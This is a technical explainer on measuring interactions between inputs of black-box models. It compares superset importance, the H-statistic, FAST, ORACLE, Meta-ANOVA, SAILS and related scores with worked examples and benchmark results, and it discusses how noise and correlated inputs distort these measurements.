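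*Derivative-based* methods offer another shortcut for smooth functions. *Derivative-Based Sensitivity Measures for Interactions* uses Poincaré's inequality to put an upper limit on superset importance. For inputs uniform between 0 and 1, the superset importance of a pair is at most the average square of the second derivative ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ, divided by π⁴. For x₂x₃, this derivative is 1, so the limit is about 1/97, compared with the true value of 1/144. A pair with a small limit can be skipped, but a large limit doesn't prove that the pair matters. The limit fails for functions with jumps, such as the threshold functions above, because their derivatives are zero almost everywhere.

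### Noise makes an additive function look non-additive

Suppose that each query returns the true output plus a random error with mean zero and variance s², independent of the other errors. A mixed difference then contains four errors, which add 4s² to its average square. Dividing by four leaves

E[Ĉ(i,j)] = C(i,j) + s².

The bias doesn't shrink with more draws, so the score for every pair in a perfectly additive function settles near s² instead of zero. For larger sets, 2ᵏ errors and a divisor of 2ᵏ give the same bias. The bias also prevents pruning, since no set appears to have a score of zero.

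Modest noise can double the estimated cost of an interaction. In x₁ + x₂x₃, where the output has a standard deviation of 0.36, noise with a standard deviation of 0.083 is enough to do this. Noise has a similar effect on the earlier classifier, whose two inputs each add 2 to the log-odds, if a tester estimates each probability from 10 sampled replies. A quarter of the true squared mixed difference is 0.014, and sampling noise adds 0.016.

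One correction is to query each of many inputs twice, estimate s² as half the average squared difference between the two outputs, and subtract that estimate. The repeated inputs should come from the same draws as the test, because the noise may vary across inputs.

Another correction, which doesn't require estimating s², is to run the four queries twice and multiply the two mixed differences instead of squaring one. Their errors are independent, so the product averages 4C(i,j), with no bias from the noise. This takes eight queries per draw instead of four. In the three-query version, the bias comes from using the same noisy starting output in both changes. Querying the starting point separately for each change removes that bias and needs only one extra query per draw.

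A corrected estimate can be negative, and the tester should keep negative values when averaging, because replacing them with zero would bring back an upward bias. The correction does not remove random error. For an additive function with normally distributed noise and a known s², the standard error after n draws is s²√(2/n), or about 6.5% of s² with 476 draws.

Repeated queries cannot correct for rounding, because the same input always rounds to the same output. The mixed difference stays wrong even though the repeats agree.

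### Two ways to search

A tester can't score every set of inputs when a function has many of them, even with an estimator that takes little compute. Hooker gave two search algorithms that make different assumptions about where the interactions are.

The breadth-first search assumes that large interactions are less likely than small ones. Herren and colleagues present a modified version, which works as follows:

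1. Estimate the total variance of the output, and choose a share of it, ε, that may remain unexplained.
2. Score the single inputs by their cost of exclusion, and rank them.
3. Add their components to the model one at a time, starting with the most costly, and keep a running total of the variance explained.
4. Stop when the total exceeds 1 − ε of the output's variance. Otherwise go on to the pairs, then the triples and so on.

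The running total has to use each component's variance. Adding up costs instead would count larger interactions several times, because the cost of every pair inside a triple already includes the triple's variance.

The stopping rule can make the search miss an interaction. Herren and colleagues tested the search on x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₂x₃. In 100 simulations with 500 draws each, the search always ranked the four real components correctly. If the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, the main effects have variances of 12/144, 27/144 and 27/144, and the interaction has a variance of 1/144, so the main effects explain 98.5% of the total. With ε set at 5%, the search stops there and reports an additive function without scoring any pairs, but with ε at 1% it continues and finds the interaction.

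A tester can ignore 1.5% of the variance if the goal is a good approximation, but to find out whether two particular inputs interact, the tester should score that pair directly, regardless of the running total.

The search can also stop at a fixed size, such as pairs. If the components up to that size explain too little of the variance, the remainder must come from larger interactions. Owen gives a quick way to limit the interactions' share of the variance before searching. For each input, add up the variance of every component that includes it. Summed over all inputs, these totals equal Σ|u|σ²_u, where |u| is the number of inputs in a component. Dividing this sum by the total variance and subtracting 1 gives an upper limit on the share of the variance that comes from interactions. The check takes d + 1 queries per draw for d inputs, or 21 per draw for 20 inputs. If the limit is below ε,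 the search is unnecessary.

Hooker's depth-first search is for functions in which only a few inputs matter but may interact in large groups. A depth-first search follows one branch to its end before starting another. With sets of inputs, it might start from x₁, add x₂, then x₃, and turn back when the cost becomes negligible. Monotonicity justifies turning back, because adding more inputs can't raise the cost again.

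The two assumptions lead to very different amounts of work. Suppose five of 100 inputs matter and all five interact together. A breadth-first search has to score 4,950 pairs before it reaches the triples, unless it first drops the inputs with zero cost. Dropping them leaves only 26 sets of two or more inputs. If all 100 inputs matter a little and only neighboring pairs interact, following each branch separately doesn't reduce the work, and the breadth-first search can stop after the pairs.

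*Meta-ANOVA* (2024) presents a related algorithm that queries a trained black-box model to screen out unnecessary interactions. The algorithm then fits a functional ANOVA model with the remaining interactions as a readable substitute for that model.

### Hooker's ten-input test function

Hooker tested the method on a function that later researchers have used as a benchmark:

f = π^(x₁x₂) √(2x₃) − arcsin(x₄) + log(x₃ + x₅) − (x₉/x₁₀) √(x₇/x₈) − x₂x₇.

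In the version that Sorokina and colleagues describe, x₄, x₅, x₈ and x₁₀ are uniform between 0.6 and 1, and the other inputs are uniform between 0 and 1. The input x₆ has no effect, and x₄ has only a main effect.

The first term of the formula makes x₁, x₂ and x₃ interact as a triple, and the fraction makes x₇, x₈, x₉ and x₁₀ interact as a group of four. In addition, x₃ interacts with x₅, and x₂ with x₇. Including the subsets of these two groups, the function has 11 interacting pairs out of 45 possible, five triples out of 120 and one group of four out of 210.

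Integrating the formula, with natural logarithms, gives the superset importance of each pair and of the two largest groups:

| Inputs | Source | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂ | First term | 3.6% |
| x₁, x₃ | First term | 1.2% |
| x₂, x₃ | First term | 1.2% |
| x₇, x₉ | Fraction | 1.2% |
| x₂, x₇ | Product | 0.8% |
| x₉, x₁₀ | Fraction | 0.2% |
| x₇, x₁₀ | Fraction | 0.1% |
| x₃, x₅ | Logarithm | 0.06% |
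| x₈, x₉ | Fraction | 0.06% |
| x₇, x₈ | Fraction | 0.03% |
| x₈, x₁₀ | Fraction | 0.005% |
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | First term | 0.4% |
| x₇, x₈, x₉, x₁₀ | Fraction | 0.0001% |

The shares overlap, so they don't add up to the total for all interactions, which is about 8%. The four-way interaction exists by definition, but it accounts for about a millionth of the variance, largely because x₈ and x₁₀ have narrow ranges. The five strongest pairs in the table also stood out when Sorokina and colleagues applied their own method to data from this function.

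Monotonicity reduces the search from 1,013 possible interactions to 51. The tester scores all 45 pairs and finds that 11 interact. Only five triples have all three of their pairs among those 11, and only one group of four has all four of its triples among those five, so there is no group of five to test.

The tests can also share queries. Scoring all the pairs takes 56 queries per draw: one at the starting point, 10 with one input changed and 45 with two changed. Each candidate triple then needs one more query, with all three inputs changed, and the group of four also needs one. That makes 62 queries per draw, compared with 1,024 to score every possible set. Since the formula is deterministic and its true interactions are nonzero almost everywhere, one draw is enough to find the entire structure, but measuring the strength of each interaction takes many more draws.

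A model trained on data from this function would rarely be exactly additive in any pair, so a tester would need a threshold. With a threshold of 0.15% of the variance, six pairs remain, and the only triple left to test is x₁, x₂ and x₃. The losses from removing each of the five pruned pairs add up to 0.25% of the variance, so removing all five can't lose more than that.

The function also shows why a search shouldn't choose pairs by their inputs' main effects. The main effect of x₂ accounts for only about 1% of the variance, because its positive effect through the first term nearly cancels its negative effect through −x₂x₇. The interactions involving x₂ account for over 5%. A search that discarded x₂ for its weak main effect would miss the strongest interaction in the function.

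### The interaction network graph and the total interaction index

Hooker displays the search results as a network. For pairs, each input is a point, and a line joins two inputs that interact. In the test function, x₄ and x₆ have no lines. The other eight inputs form one connected network because x₂ links the group around x₁ and x₃ to x₇, which belongs to the group of four.

Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022) point out in *REPID* that Hooker's network shows which inputs interact but not how strongly or in what way. In the test function, a line between x₈ and x₁₀ would look the same as one between x₁ and x₂, although the second interaction is about 700 times as strong. Lines between pairs also can't distinguish x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃ from x₁x₂x₃, because both give a triangle.

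Fruth, Roustant and Kuhnt (2014) later addressed interaction strength in *Total interaction index*, which gave that name to the superset importance of a pair. Fixing all the other inputs leaves a two-input function, and the index also equals the interaction variance of that function, averaged over all settings of the other inputs. Because each variance is calculated before averaging, opposite interactions in different settings can't cancel as they do in partial dependence.

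In their version of the network, Fruth and colleagues draw thicker lines for pairs with a higher index. They compared four ways of estimating the index on a product of six inputs, and Liu and Owen's estimator did best. They also proved that this estimator is asymptotically efficient, which means roughly that no other well-behaved estimator using the same kind of sample has a lower variance when the sample is large.

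Two of the other estimators relied on subtraction. The total index of a set of inputs is the variance of all components that contain at least one of them. The interaction index of a pair is the sum of the two inputs' total indices minus the total index of the pair. For x₂ and x₃ in x₁ + x₂x₃, this gives 4/144 + 4/144 − 7/144 = 1/144. If each of the three numbers has an independent standard error of 5%, the result has a standard error of 45%. The mixed difference avoids this because the large main effects cancel within each draw, before any averaging.

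The network also shows how to write the function as a sum of smaller functions, one for each group of inputs. The inputs in a group are all connected to one another, and no other input is connected to all of them. The sum is possible because every interaction connects all of its inputs to one another, so they all fit inside one group. For Hooker's function, the groups are {x₁, x₂, x₃}, {x₃, x₅}, {x₂, x₇}, {x₇, x₈, x₉, x₁₀} and x₄ alone. An input can belong to several groups, and x₂, x₃ and x₇ each belong to two.

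Fruth and colleagues applied this to a sheet-metal forming simulation with five inputs: three properties of the material, friction and the force holding the sheet in place. The output was the minimal thickness strain, a measure of how the sheet deforms. After removing the weakest lines, they were left with one function of inputs 1, 4 and 5, one of input 2 and one of input 3. Building this structure into a kriging model, which predicts the output of a slow simulation from a limited number of runs, reduced the model's prediction error by 30%.

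The same division simplifies the search for the best settings, because groups that share no inputs can be optimized separately. With 10 possible values for each input, trying every combination in the metal-forming simulation would take 100,000 runs. Optimizing the three groups separately would take 1,000 + 10 + 10 = 1,020 runs. The chosen settings could be slightly worse than the true best, however, because the division ignores interactions judged too weak to keep.

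## Other ways to score a pair of inputs

Superset importance requires queries that the tester chooses, and it gives a single number that doesn't describe the shape of an interaction. Other scores work from existing records, cover all pairs with less computation, or map the joint effect. Most of them can miss a real interaction, and some can rank a negligible one first.

### The H-statistic

Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic compares the size of the partial dependence remainder, PD(xⱼ, xₖ) − PD(xⱼ) − PD(xₖ), with the size of the pair's whole joint effect. Lou, Caruana and colleagues, in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, give the formula as

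H²ⱼₖ = Σ [PD(xⱼ, xₖ) − PD(xⱼ) − PD(xₖ)]² / Σ PD(xⱼ, xₖ)²,

where both sums run over the records in a data file and each partial dependence function has an average of zero. H² is the share of the pair's joint effect that comes from their interaction. For the loan table with an interaction of 4, the variances were 6.25 and 9 for the main effects and 1 for the interaction, so H² is 1/16.25, or about 6%.

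Because H² is a share, it changes when the main effects change, even if the interaction stays the same. Take (x₂ + c)(x₃ + c), with both inputs uniform between 0 and 1. Multiplying out gives x₂x₃ plus terms that each contain at most one input, so c has no effect on the interaction. It does affect the main effects, which appear in the denominator:

| c | Interaction variance | Main-effect variance | H² |
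|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.0069 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.0069 | 0.042 | 0.143 |
| 1 | 0.0069 | 0.375 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 0.0069 | 18.4 | 0.0004 |

Someone who ranked these four functions by H² would put the same interaction at both the top and the bottom of the list.

The denominator can also make a negligible interaction look strong. *Beyond Interaction Scores* (Gao and Sun, 2026) gives an example that amounts to 10x₁ + x₁x₂ + εx₃x₄, where every input is −1 or +1 with equal probability and ε is small. The interaction of x₁ and x₂ has a variance of 1, but the main effect of x₁ has a variance of 100, so H² is 1/101. With ε = 0.001, the interaction of x₃ and x₄ has a variance of only one millionth, but H² is 1 because neither input has a main effect. H² stays at 1 for any nonzero ε and is undefined (0/0) when ε is zero.

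Gao and Sun prove that H² ranks the weaker of two interactions first exactly when the pair with the stronger interaction has the higher ratio of main-effect variance to interaction variance. This is common in trained models, because important inputs often have large main effects, and a model that has fitted some noise contains weak interactions between inputs that don't matter.

Dropping the denominator and comparing the remainders directly solves this problem. ModelOriented's *hstats*, the web page for an R package that computes H-statistics, recommends this for comparing pairs and expresses the result in the units of the predictions. H² is still useful for judging whether two separate curves would describe a particular pair well enough.

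Both versions take many queries. Computing the joint partial dependence at each of 500 records, averaged over the same 500 records, takes 250,000 queries per pair. Using a grid of 12 values for each input reduces this to 144 queries per record, or 72,000 per pair. ModelOriented also suggests computing an overall H-statistic for each input first, then testing pairs only among the inputs that interact most strongly.

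### Gao and Sun's comparison of rankings

Gao and Sun also measured how much the denominator matters. They generated 10,000 rows of data from each of twelve functions with known interactions and repeated the experiment with 32 random seeds. They trained models on the data with XGBoost, which builds a prediction from many decision trees, and ranked the pairs in each model.

The ranking step of LENS, a method for deciding which interactions to report, scores each pair by the average square of its partial dependence remainder, computed on a grid. If the inputs are independent, this score is the variance of the pair's functional ANOVA component.

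One of their measures was Recall@15, the share of the truly interacting pairs that appear in the top 15. Using the same XGBoost models and grids, they got a Recall@15 of 0.48 with H² and 0.88 when they dropped its denominator. Their other measure, average precision, takes the rank of each true pair, finds the share of pairs down to that rank that are true, and averages those shares.

| Score | What it uses | Model | Recall@15 | Average precision |
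|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder without denominator | Outputs | XGBoost | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| TreeSHAP | Tree structure | XGBoost | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| H² | Outputs | XGBoost | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Remainder without denominator | Outputs | Neural network | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Hessians | Network derivatives | Neural network | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Neural Interaction Detection | Network weights | Neural network | 0.67 | 0.62 |
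| TreeSHAP-IQ | Tree structure | – | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Archipelago | Outputs | – | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| SHAP-IQ | Outputs | – | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Faith-Shap | Outputs | – | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| hstats | Outputs | – | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Iterative random forests | Tree structure | – | 0.44 | 0.22 |

TreeSHAP-IQ, SHAP-IQ and Faith-Shap compute Shapley interaction indices, which divide a prediction among inputs and groups of inputs. For the last six rows, Gao and Sun ran reference implementations and did not name a model, so differences between those rows may come partly from the models. Even so, the hstats result is close to their own result for H², so a programming error is an unlikely explanation.

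The mistakes follow the pattern the formula predicts. In 96 of the runs, 88% of the false pairs in H²'s top 15 joined two irrelevant inputs. In one run with 30 inputs and 435 pairs, the ten true pairs had the ten largest remainders, but only five ranked in the top 15 by H². The other ten pairs in the top 15 joined irrelevant inputs, and their interaction variances were about 10,000 to 100,000 times smaller than the weakest true pair's.

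However, ten of the benchmark's twelve functions come from earlier studies, which count two inputs as a true pair whenever they share a term in the formula, even if the interaction is weak. Gao and Sun measured these interactions in a related experiment and found that 40 of the 104 true pairs had a strength below 2% of the function's standard deviation, and that two did not interact over the range of the inputs. Each recall figure therefore depends partly on pairs whose interaction hardly affects the output.

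### Interactions that cancel in the average

Dropping the denominator doesn't help if the remainder is zero, as it was for x₁ and x₂ in the earlier example, x₁x₂x₃. If all three inputs are independently −1 or +1 with equal probability, the partial dependence surface is flat for every pair, so H² is 0/0.

Every pair has a superset importance of 1, the entire variance of the function. Two random draws differ in both inputs of a pair a quarter of the time, so the chance that 20 draws all miss the interaction is about 0.3%.

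With real records, the surface is rarely exactly flat. If x₃ is +1 in 260 of 500 records, its average is 0.04 and the surface becomes 0.04x₁x₂. The squared remainder on an even grid is only 0.0016, but H² is 1 because the surface has no main effects. A small change in the records can therefore take H² from undefined to its highest possible value.

Gao and Sun acknowledge that their method has this blind spot, and that an interaction can also cancel when its sign differs between subgroups. A tester can avoid the problem without extra queries, because the method already computes a table of outputs for each context before averaging the tables. The tester can instead remove the main effects from each table, square what remains and then average. When the inputs are independent, this gives the superset importance. If this number is much larger than the squared remainder of the averaged table, most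 of the joint effect depends on other inputs.

The overall H-statistic for a single input can also help detect interactions that pair scores miss. It compares the function with the sum of two parts, one for that input and one for all the others together. For x₁x₂x₃, both parts are zero, so the statistic is 1 for each input. Strong interactions for single inputs but none for pairs suggest that three or more inputs interact together.

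### Squared second derivatives

For smooth functions of numbers, another possible score is the average square of the second derivative ∂²f/∂xⱼ∂xₖ. To estimate it, the tester takes a mixed difference over a small square of input values, divides it by the square's area, squares the result and averages over many places.

This score measures how sharply the effect of one input changes with the other, which can differ greatly from how much the interaction changes the output. For example, with inputs uniform between 0 and 1, the function 0.01 sin(100x₂) sin(100x₃) has an interaction variance of about 0.000025, or 1/280 of that of x₂x₃. But its average squared second derivative is about 2,500, compared with 1 for x₂x₃. The score also depends on the units of the inputs, since measuring an income in thousands of pounds instead of pounds multiplies the derivative by 1,000.

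Functions with sharp bends cause a different problem, because the second derivative can be zero even when the inputs interact. Many neural networks use a function that is zero below a threshold and rises in a straight line above it. A simple example is max(0, x₂ + x₃ − 1). At the corners of the unit square its values are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the mixed difference is 1 and the inputs interact. But the second derivative is zero everywhere except along the bend, where it doesn't exist.

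Estimates from small squares then depend on the squares' size. Most squares miss the bend and give zero, while the few that cross it give very large values. With sides of 0.1, the average squared estimate is about 7, and with sides of 0.01 it is about 67. This average keeps growing as the squares shrink, but a small sample of squares may miss the bend completely and give zero. Models built from decision trees have jumps instead of bends, which makes the problem worse.

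### The quadrilateral measure

Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, avoids derivatives by comparing outputs at widely separated points. The measure tests one input against all the others together. Take two input records, x and z, and exchange their values of input i. The measure is

Qᵢ = f(x) − f(x with i from z) − f(z with i from x) + f(z).

This is a mixed difference that treats all the remaining inputs together as the second input. If input i interacts with no other input, the difference is zero. If Qᵢ is zero for every input and every pair of points, the function is a sum of single-input functions.

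If the inputs are independent, a quarter of the average of Qᵢ² equals the total variance of all interactions that contain input i. The derivation is the same as for the four-query estimator of superset importance. Qᵢ also detects x₁x₂x₃ in the example above, because it doesn't average over the other inputs before squaring.

The measure works well as a first screen. All the inputs can share the queries at x and z, so each draw takes 2d + 2 queries for d inputs. For Hooker's ten-input test function, 22 queries are enough to show that x₄ and x₆ have no interactions at the tested points. Dropping them leaves 28 of the 45 pairs. The measure doesn't show which inputs the other eight interact with, so the remaining pairs still need their own scores.

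Di Cecco used the measure mainly as a training penalty to push a neural network toward an additive function. On California house-price data, a light penalty reduced the interaction measure from 0.855 to 0.073. The average squared prediction error rose only from 0.370 to 0.378, so the large interactions in the original network were hardly necessary for accuracy.

A large score also did not reliably predict which interactions would survive the penalty. In one run, the interactions of longitude shrank by a factor of about 1,500, while those of average household occupancy, which had started as the smallest, shrank by a factor of only 6. Across 20 runs on four datasets, the rank correlation between an input's interaction before and after the penalty averaged 0.25 and ranged from −0.26 to 0.81. A score describes one trained model, and another model with nearly the same accuracy may have a different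 ranking.

### Scoring all pairs from existing records with FAST

Lou and colleagues developed FAST in 2013 to decide which pairs to add to an otherwise additive model. They call the resulting model a GA²M, and a reader can still inspect all of it, because each single-input part fits on a graph and each pair fits on a heat map. FAST works as follows:

1. Fit an additive model and subtract its predictions from the data.
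2. For each pair, cut the range of each input once, which divides the records into four quadrants.
3. Predict the leftover value in each quadrant by the quadrant's average.
4. Try all the possible cuts, and score the pair by how much the best ones reduce the squared error.

Running totals make this quick because the program doesn't have to reread the records for each new cut. Lou and colleagues tested FAST on 10,000 points from Hooker's function. Ranking all 45 pairs took less than a second, and fitting the additive model brought the total to about 10 seconds. The method of Sorokina and colleagues took almost a week.

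FAST ranked 10 of the 11 true pairs at the top of the list, missing only the weakest pair, x₈ and x₁₀. The task is much harder with more inputs. With 100 inputs, which form 4,950 pairs, FAST needed a million or more records to reach an average precision above 0.7.

The original method learns from recorded outcomes, so it tests for interactions in the data, not in a model. To test a black box, the tester can replace the outcomes with the model's outputs for the same records. Lou and colleagues did not test this use, but the procedure does not depend on where the outputs come from. Scoring all the pairs takes one query per record. If new queries are impossible, the tester can use a log of past inputs and outputs.

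The four quadrants limit what FAST can detect. For inputs uniform between 0 and 1, the best quadrants capture about 66% of the variance of sin(2πx₂) sin(2πx₃). Doubling the frequency of both waves leaves the interaction just as strong, but the best quadrants then capture only about 8% of the variance. FAST also misses the interaction in x₁x₂x₃ when each input is ±1, because the output averages zero in every quadrant.

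False pairs can come from the additive model in step 1. If that model doesn't fit an input's curve perfectly, some of the curve remains in the leftover values, and a pair containing that input can appear to explain it. In one of Gao and Sun's experiments, only three of 1,225 pairs interacted. They used prediction error on separate data to choose how many of FAST's top pairs to keep, up to 20. Every run kept 20 pairs, including the three real ones, and 83% of the false pairs contained one input with a main effect. FAST is therefore better for choosing pairs to test than for deciding which of them interact.

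Pairwise interactions often seem to be enough for prediction. Lou and colleagues found that adding them to an additive model cut its error by an average of 16% across five regression datasets. Random forests, which can use interactions of any size, averaged 17% less error than the additive model. On five classification datasets, the reductions were 19% with pairwise interactions and 21% with random forests.

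### Fitting a table for each pair with ORACLE

FAST scores each pair using a very rough fit. *ORACLE* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) fits a more detailed substitute for the model. It divides each input's range into a few bins, then fits one table for each input and one for each pair, all at once, so that the sum of the tables is as close as possible to the model's outputs. It then removes the row and column averages from each pair's table and scores the pair by the typical size of the remaining entries. The table also shows where in the input range the interaction occurs.

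ORACLE needs only one output per record, but it must estimate many values. With 20 inputs and five bins each, there are 3,121 independent values: one constant, 80 for the single inputs and 16 for each of the 190 pairs. The number of records must be well above that.

More bins don't always give better results. On a dataset of airfoil noise, Kim and colleagues measured how well the ranking matched the trained network's interactions, on a scale where 1 is perfect and the top places count most. The ranking scored 0.98 with five bins and 0.85 with nine. Nine bins per input divide each pair into 81 cells, some of which contain too few records for a good estimate.

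On that dataset, averaging the outputs for each pair separately also scored higher (0.99) than the full method, which fits all the tables together (0.91). The airfoil data have only five inputs, so this is weak evidence about larger problems, but it is a reason to try the simpler calculation first.

Kim and colleagues report that ORACLE ranked pairs better than five Shapley-based methods in nearly all their tests on three regression datasets. The comparison favors ORACLE in two ways. The correct ranking came from ANOVA interaction strengths, which ORACLE estimates, rather than from Shapley indices. The Shapley methods also had a fixed sampling budget, and Kim and colleagues note that other settings might narrow the gap. ORACLE did less well on internal representations of images and text, where individual inputs have no clear meaning. Because it fits only single inputs and pairs, it can't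 detect x₁x₂x₃ with inputs of ±1 either.

### Measuring how slopes vary

If an input doesn't interact with any other, changing it has the same effect whatever values the other inputs take. Two recent methods therefore measure the slope of the output with respect to one input and check whether the slope varies with the other inputs.

*Meta-ANOVA* scores an input by how much the function's slope in that input varies when the input is held fixed and the others change. For x₁ + x₂x₃, the slope in x₁ is always 1, so its score is zero and every interaction containing x₁ can be ruled out. The slope in x₂ is x₃, and the slope in x₃ is x₂. Both slopes vary, so x₂ and x₃ remain candidates and form the only possible pair.

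The method scores a pair by how much the function's second derivative with respect to the two inputs varies across contexts, which shows whether the pair belongs to a larger interaction. For x₂x₃ this derivative is always 1, so the pair scores zero even though the inputs interact. A pair stays in the search if both of its inputs have high individual scores.

This screening rule can keep pairs that don't interact. In x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, all four slopes vary, so the rule keeps all six pairs, although only two interact. *Meta-ANOVA* describes a further step for selecting the real interactions. The rule does detect the interaction in x₁x₂x₃ when the inputs are ±1, because the effect of x₁ depends on the product of the other two.

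*Meta-ANOVA* reports that, on average across ten test functions, its method has a 92% chance of ranking an interacting pair above a non-interacting one. This compares with 95% for Neural Interaction Detection, 87% for the method of Sorokina and colleagues, and 76% for RuleFit, the rule-based method of Friedman and Popescu. The figures for the other methods come from an earlier paper, so the methods did not all analyze the same trained models.

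Each slope takes two queries, so measuring one at each of 500 recorded values in each of 500 contexts takes 500,000 queries per input. The tester must also choose the step size for the slopes, which brings back the problem with bends and jumps.

*SAILS* (Heiß, Herbinger et al., 2026) uses slopes to find out what form an interaction takes. The method divides the range of one input into intervals. For each record in an interval, it queries the model with that input set to each end of the interval and the record's other values unchanged. The slope is the difference between the two outputs divided by the width of the interval. An additive model fitted in each interval then shows how the slope depends on each of the other inputs.

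For example, the slope of x₁³ + x₂ + 0.5x₁x₂ with respect to x₁ is 3x₁² + 0.5x₂. Within a narrow interval of x₁, the first term hardly changes, so the slope varies with x₂ along a line that rises by 0.5 per unit. The line is the same in every interval, so the interaction is linear in x₁. If the curves for different intervals have the same shape but different heights, the interaction is a function of x₁ times a function of x₂. If their shapes differ, the interaction is neither linear in x₁ nor such a product, and Heiß and colleagues plot the joint effect instead.

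SAILS takes two queries per record for each input. With 1,000 records and 20 inputs, that is 40,000 queries, which cover every pair twice, once from each input in the pair.

The method also produces p-values, but Heiß and colleagues treat them only as a rule of thumb. The standard test assumes that the slopes contain independent random errors, but these slopes come directly from a model with no random error. Heiß and colleagues also report weaker results when inputs are strongly correlated or there are larger interactions.

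For the function x₁x₂x₃ with inputs of ±1, the effect of x₁ depends on the product x₂x₃, which an additive model can't represent. SAILS would therefore report no interaction between x₁ and either x₂ or x₃. But its additive model would explain none of the variation in the effect of x₁, and Heiß and colleagues recommend checking the fit for this reason.

### Methods that need access to the model's internals

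Gao and Sun's comparison includes some scores that require more than queries to the function. TreeSHAP uses the structure of the decision trees, and Integrated Hessians requires derivatives from inside a neural network.

Neural Interaction Detection uses a network's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each unit affects the next. *Detecting Statistical Interactions From Neural Network Weights* (Tsang, Cheng and Liu, 2017) relies on the fact that inputs can interact only if they lead to a common hidden unit, which combines them before applying a curved or bent function. For each unit in the first layer, the method averages the sizes of the weights from the inputs in question, using an average that is zero if any weight is zero. It then multiplies this average by an estimate of the unit's influence on the output, calculated from the later layers' weights. The method needs no queries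 and can find interactions among any number of inputs without testing every possible group.

Someone without access to a model's internals can't use TreeSHAP or Neural Interaction Detection on it. They could train a new model to imitate its outputs and use the methods on that, but the scores would then describe the imitation. Internal access wasn't needed to rank pairs well in Gao and Sun's tests, where the remainder without its denominator did about as well as TreeSHAP and Integrated Hessians and better than Neural Interaction Detection.

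### Choosing a score

If the tester can choose the queries and wants to know whether particular inputs interact, superset importance is usually the best choice, because opposite effects can't cancel. The other scores are useful when there are too many pairs, when only records are available or when the form of the interaction matters.

| Question | Score | Queries | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
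| Does this pair interact, alone or in a larger group? | Superset importance | 4 per draw | Needs many draws if some values are rare |
| How strong is the pair's average joint effect? | Partial dependence remainder without denominator | 144 per context on a 12 × 12 grid | Opposite effects cancel |
| What share of the pair's joint effect is interaction? | H² | Same as above | Misleading for comparing pairs |
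| Which inputs interact with anything? | Quadrilateral measure | 2d + 2 per draw for d inputs | Doesn't identify the other inputs involved |
| How sharply does one input's effect change with the other in a smooth function? | Squared second derivative | 4 per point | Unreliable for functions with bends or jumps |
| Which pairs should be tested first? | FAST, fitted to the outputs | 1 per record for all pairs | Misses fine patterns and can pick up leftover main effects |
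| Where in the input range do pairs interact? | ORACLE | 1 per record for all pairs | Needs enough records in every cell |
| Which larger groups can be ruled out? | Meta-ANOVA | 2 per slope for single inputs, 4 per second derivative for pairs | Keeps some pairs that don't interact |
| What form does the interaction take? | SAILS | 2 per record for each input | Weak for larger interactions and correlated inputs |

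## When the inputs are correlated

Most of the scores above swap values between records, and the variance formulas assume independent inputs, but real inputs are rarely independent. In a lender's files, for instance, income tends to rise with age. Swapping values then creates applicants unlike any in the training data, so the test measures how the model extrapolates. Correlation also makes the split between main effects and interactions less clear, even when the function is known exactly.

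### Queries unlike any real record

*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model whose inputs include gender and pregnancy. Someone who shuffles the pregnancy column will query the model about pregnant men as often as about pregnant women. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) adds the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born.

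Less absurd combinations cause the same problem. If two normally distributed inputs each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the gap between them exceeds 1.34 in only 0.3% of real records, but in about 34% of pairs whose values come from different records. Two of the four-query estimator's queries use such mixed pairs. The other two keep the pair's values together, but one of them combines a pair from one record with the other inputs from another record, which can also be impossible.

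A model's predictions for such inputs depend on how it was built. Hooker and Mentch trained random forests, which average many decision trees, on 200 points where the output was x₁ plus a little noise and x₂ had no effect. The inputs had a correlation of 0.9, so the points lay along the diagonal of a square. Near the diagonal, the forests' predictions depended almost entirely on x₁. In the two empty corners they depended on both inputs, because each tree extended a local average from whichever part of the data its splits reached.

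In a larger experiment with ten inputs and 2,000 records, Hooker and Mentch ranked inputs by how much shuffling each one hurt the predictions. In both random forests and neural networks, the two correlated inputs ranked above three others with the same true effect. They often ranked above an input whose effect was 20% larger. Linear models ranked the inputs correctly, because a straight line fitted in one region continues unchanged into the next.

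Extrapolation can create interactions as well as exaggerate importance. Suppose the training data come from x₁ + x₂, with both inputs between 0 and 1 and always close together. A tree might predict about 0 near (0, 0) and about 2 near (1, 1), and extend the low value into the empty corners at (0, 1) and (1, 0). Its mixed difference across the square is about 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2. The tree contains this interaction, but x₁ + x₂ doesn't, and no record in the data shows it.

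### Why x₁x₂ and x₁² can look the same

Suppose x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0 and 1 and never differ by more than 0.05. Three functions then give nearly the same outputs on every record:

| Inputs (x₁, x₂) | x₁x₂ | x₁² | (x₁² + x₂²)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.60, 0.62) | 0.3720 | 0.3600 | 0.3722 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0), never occurs | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1), never occurs | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
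| Mixed difference over the square | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first function has an interaction and the other two are additive. On the data, x₁x₂ and x₁² differ by at most 0.05. The third function is closer still, because

(x₁² + x₂²)/2 − x₁x₂ = (x₁ − x₂)²/2,

which is at most 0.00125 when the inputs are within 0.05 of each other. A learning algorithm could settle on any of the three with almost the same accuracy. The mixed difference over the full square tells the tester which one it settled on, but the training data hardly affected that choice.

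Smaller steps keep the queries among the real records but make the signal much weaker. All four corners of a square of side 0.05 can fit inside the data, but for x₁x₂ the mixed difference over that square is 0.05² = 0.0025, or 1/400 of its value over the full square. If the system rounds its outputs to two decimal places, the rounding error in a mixed difference can reach 0.02, eight times the signal.

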